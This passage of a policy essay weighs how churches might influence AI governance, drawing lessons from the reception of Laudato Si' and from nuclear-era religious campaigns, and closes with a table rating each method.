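Researchers at Yale and George Mason universities interviewed the same 905 people that spring and again in October. They found that Americans, and Catholics especially, had become more concerned about global warming, and the researchers gave Francis part of the credit, Commonweal reported. Schonfeld and Winter-Levy (2020), in *Factual or Moral Persuasion in the United States?*, later analysed what appears to be the same survey, so their study is not independent confirmation. They found that Catholics who went to church every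 week had moved further towards supporting action than everyone else had.

These Catholics had also become more likely to see climate change as a religious issue, and the sceptics among them had become surer that it was happening, though neither result is quite statistically significant by the usual standard. Schonfeld and Winter-Levy found that people who had become surer that the climate was warming wanted more done about it, while seeing it as a religious issue made little difference. Something else might have changed both their beliefs and their policy views, but the finding suggests that Francis persuaded people more as a source of information than as a moral authority.

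Other researchers found less. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Pope's Encyclical Did Not Raise Broad Public Concern Over Climate Change* reports no broad rise in concern, based on interviews with about 2,750 people shortly before and after the encyclical was published. Liberals who knew of the encyclical were more worried than other liberals, but conservatives who knew of it were less worried than other conservatives. The encyclical did not necessarily cause this split, since people who had heard of it probably followed politics more closely and were already more partisan. Conservative Catholics resolved the conflict between their pope and their party by deciding that the Pope was not very credible on climate change. A second Annenberg study found no direct effect on beliefs about how serious climate change was, only an indirect effect among people who came to think the Pope more credible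 on the subject.

Any effect seems to have faded by 2023, when Catholics were no more likely than other Americans to call climate change a serious problem (The Evangelist's *Poll*, 2023). Many of them had heard little about it from their bishops. The sociologist Sabrina Danielsen and two colleagues checked 12,077 columns by American bishops and found only 56 that described climate change as real or already happening. Of the 201 bishops, 74 percent never mentioned it in their columns (Newswise's *U.S. bishops silent on moral issue of climate change, new study finds*). Parishioners had likewise heard little about the 1983 letter.

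Americans are less firmly divided along party lines over AI than they were over climate in 2015, when Pope Francis published *Laudato Si'*. This gives Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI an advantage, because a conservative Catholic can worry about superintelligence without breaking with other conservatives. But if facts persuade better than moral appeals, Leo is at a disadvantage. Francis could cite a solid scientific consensus on climate, while experts still disagree sharply about how likely people are to lose control of AI.

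### Congregations as a network

The Dutch church council IKV and the American freeze campaign both organised through congregations, and did best when local groups had one simple demand and a way to act on it. Public opinion on AI looks favourable for a similar campaign. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to keep safety rules for AI even if that meant developing it more slowly. But the freeze was nearly as popular, and its support weakened once opponents campaigned against it.

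Campaigners also lack a demand that everyone can repeat. "Stop superintelligence until it is safe" is a clear slogan, but people disagree about what superintelligence is and how to tell whether it is safe. Narrower proposals, such as rules on the computing power used to train a model, are easier to check but much harder to explain to a congregation.

The network of congregations has weakened. Gallup found that about 70 percent of Americans belonged to a church, synagogue or mosque at the end of the 1990s, and 47 percent in 2020. The share of Americans who rated the clergy's honesty and ethics highly fell from 67 percent in 1985 to 30 percent in 2024. People may still trust their own pastor more than they trust clergy in general, but a national campaign can no longer assume that a minister's endorsement will reassure outsiders. Mainline Protestants, who did much of the local work for the freeze,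 have lost the most members. A campaign today would depend more on evangelicals, Black churches and Latter-day Saints, who have different politics and would want different arguments.

Everyday harms from AI could draw people into campaigning, as fallout from nuclear tests did in the 1950s. Parents already worry about what chatbots tell their children, and workers worry about their jobs. But these people might leave once the harms recede, as most campaigners did after the test ban. If AI companies made their products safer for children but kept building more powerful systems, a movement made up mainly of worried parents might collapse.

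### Private mediation

Norman Cousins could carry messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev because both leaders wanted an agreement, neither fully trusted what he heard through official channels, and both were willing to talk to him. The American and Chinese governments have less need for such a go-between at the moment. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House expected to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two leaders also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

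The United States and China have settled much less about what to do. Two days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had publicly explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. On 19 November the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into what it means, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened its limits on selling advanced chips to China just before the meeting.

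Talks about AI could easily run into a misunderstanding like the one over inspections that Cousins helped to calm in 1963, because the terms are so vague. A religious mediator might then be useful, but it is hard to say who that would be. The Vatican has no diplomatic relations with Beijing, but it had none with Moscow in 1962 either, and it has had an agreement with Beijing on choosing bishops since 2018. Trump has publicly attacked Pope Leo. Kennedy trusted Cousins, but no religious figure is known to have the confidence of both Trump and Xi on this subject. A retired official or a scientist whom both governments know is a likelier choice, perhaps with a church as host.

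### Appeals to workers' consciences

Hardly any Pantex workers resigned when Bishop Matthiesen asked them to in 1981, because each would have had to act alone, lose a salary and be replaced. AI researchers are in a much stronger position because they are scarce and well paid, and rival companies compete to employ them. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and he was back within days. The episode shows how much power the employees had, although they used it to reinstate him and not to slow the company down.

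They have since organised over the technology itself. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that AI might soon take over AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing this work. The signatories included Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324 signatories.

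Signing required little courage because bosses were among the signatories. The employees did not ask any company to slow down, and none promised to resign. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had talked to "don't want a pause" but want the option of one. The signatories wrote that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. This is a reasonable argument, and the freeze campaigners made a similar one when they asked both superpowers to stop. But it also lets a researcher sign and go back to the same work. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces a company statement in which OpenAI itself supported the idea.

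An earlier letter was closer to what Matthiesen wanted. Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI urged their companies to resist pressure from the American military to loosen restrictions on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. They signed after the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for refusing to let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, so they were asking their employers to risk the same treatment. Such protests can work for a time. In 2018 several thousand Google employees objected to a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in 2025.

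None of these protests needed the churches. Clergy have no special authority over most AI researchers, just as Matthiesen had none over most Pantex workers. Clergy could still help the few who are thinking of leaving, by listening in confidence and introducing them to others in the same position. Researchers need legal advice more than they need a fund like Matthiesen's $10,000 one, because leaving can mean giving up valuable shares. Until 2024, OpenAI had departing employees sign agreements under which they could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company.

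Refusing to work on the technology is probably the method that gains most from the shift from nuclear weapons to AI. A company can replace ten researchers who resign one at a time, but a few hundred who refused the same project together could stop it. Rival companies would continue, however, unless their staff also refused.

### Religious members of a governing party

IKV gained its influence through a few Christian Democrats who could have brought down the Dutch government and whose voters went to church. In the United States, the nearest equivalent is the Republican Party's evangelical base. Some Republicans in Congress have already resisted the White House and AI companies. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year block on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill. Marsha Blackburn, a conservative Republican from Tennessee, led the effort with a Democrat, mainly out of concern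 for children and musicians. That September Josh Hawley, an evangelical Republican from Missouri, joined a Democrat in proposing that developers submit their most advanced models to government testing before releasing them.

But a revolt in Congress cannot bring down a president the way a few deputies could have brought down van Agt. A majority in either the House or the Senate can block a bill, but imposing a limit over a president's veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. A president can also act without Congress, as Trump did in December 2025 when he signed an order telling the government to challenge state AI laws in court.

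To put pressure on a party, religious voters also have to be willing to leave it. White evangelical voters have been loyal, as Komeito's were. About four in five supported Trump in 2024, for reasons that had little to do with AI. Evangelical leaders can therefore expect Republicans to listen to them, but the party has little reason to fear them on AI unless the issue starts to decide votes in primaries.

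They may have more influence over state laws. Bonatesta reports that Republicans lost their majorities in at least ten state legislative chambers in November 2026. Religious conservatives in those states will now need Democratic partners, which should be easier to find on child safety than on most of their other concerns. The Dutch method could also work in European countries that have coalition governments, but few of the leading AI companies are based there.

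### A treaty among states without the technology

The 2017 ban treaty has influenced diplomats' language and some investors, but its members had no nuclear weapons to give up and supplied little that the nuclear powers needed. Some countries without a leading AI developer have much more leverage over AI. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of those chips. The European Union can set conditions for any company that wants to sell AI to its citizens. A treaty that included such countries could restrict what the leading companies buy and sell, even if the United States and China refused to join.

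However, these countries are close to the United States, so they are unlikely to cut off American companies. The Dutch government voted against the nuclear ban because of its place in NATO, and Taiwan depends on American support against China. Existing chip controls mainly serve to keep China behind, so China would probably see a treaty built on them as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Hatz cites researchers who think the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan for the same reason. According to those researchers, the NPT became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and saw a common interest in stopping the spread of the bomb.

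A treaty that the suppliers didn't join would be only a statement of principle. Churches could help bring one about, as they did with the nuclear ban treaty in 2017, and campaigners might cite it in parliaments and courts. But the nuclear ban treaty took ten years from the founding of ICAN to the UN vote, and the most important decisions about AI may be made sooner than that.

### Money and access

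Several of these methods require religious bodies to spend time with AI companies, and most would cost more than small groups have. Companies and wealthy donors have offered both time and money, but accepting either may discourage a group from voicing criticism or give opponents a way to discredit it. A campaign that depends on one donor may also adopt that donor's opinions about AI.

The need for access is a good reason for faith communities to meet with AI companies, but not to accept grants from them. Nobody can influence a company without talking to it, and the American bishops learned a great deal by questioning officials. But the bishops paid for their own work. If the government had been funding them, they would have found it harder to strengthen their letter after officials had praised a milder draft.

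Large churches can afford to follow the bishops' example, but a new interfaith group with two employees may need a grant to exist. It could at least publish the names of its donors and avoid depending on any one of them. Advisers to companies could insist on the right to publish their advice, so that outsiders can see whether the company followed it. One practical test of a group's independence is whether it has ever publicly disagreed with its funders, and the test should apply equally whether those funders want to stop AI or sell it.

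The table sets out what each method needs and how well AI meets that need today.

| Method | Condition | Verdict for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a site | Residents already object, and the developer can go elsewhere | Works now, but mostly moves or delays construction |
| Writing a teaching document in public | Experts and decision-makers feel obliged to answer, and parishes pass the result on | Could inform debate if regularly updated; weak effect on the public unless local clergy take part |
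| Congregations as a network | One simple demand, with active local groups | Partly met: the public is worried, but the demand is unclear and many churches are smaller |
| Private mediation | Rivals want a deal but distrust official channels, and both trust the messenger | Little need while the leaders talk directly; possibly useful if talks stall |
| Appeals to workers' consciences | Workers can afford to refuse, act together and are hard to replace | Much better prospects than at Pantex, though clergy would play a supporting part |
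| Religious members of a governing party | A thin majority, and members willing to defect | Can block bills in Congress; unlikely to force limits on a president |
| A treaty among states without the technology | Members control something the leading powers need | Strong only if chip suppliers join, which is unlikely; otherwise a slow way to build a norm |
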